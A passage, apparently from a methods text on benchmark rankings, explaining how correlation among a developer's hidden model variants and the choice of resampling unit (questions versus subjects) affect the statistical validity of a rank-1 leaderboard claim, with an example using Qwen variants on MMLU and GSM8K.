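The leads change little because pairing cancels most of the variation between subjects. The third lead is borderline, with a p-value of 0.0497 from a bootstrap by subject. The needed correlation rises for rank 1 because the model's and its competitor's scores share more variation when subjects vary. Subtracting the competitor's score then removes more of the variation that the hidden variants share, so their leads are closer to independent.

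Similarity between variants also depends on the sampling unit. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and averaged their scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The median correlation between the variants' scores was 0.46 when they resampled questions and 0.92 when they resampled subjects. When questions are resampled, GSM8K accounts for 91% of the variance because it has only 1,319 questions to MMLU's 14,042, and the variants often solve different GSM8K problems. When subjects are resampled, MMLU accounts for 87%, and the variants have nearly the same strong and weak subjects. A correlation of 0.92 would be enough for the rank-1 claim, but the Qwen variants' score covers only two of the six benchmarks, and only the developer can measure the correlation among its hidden variants.
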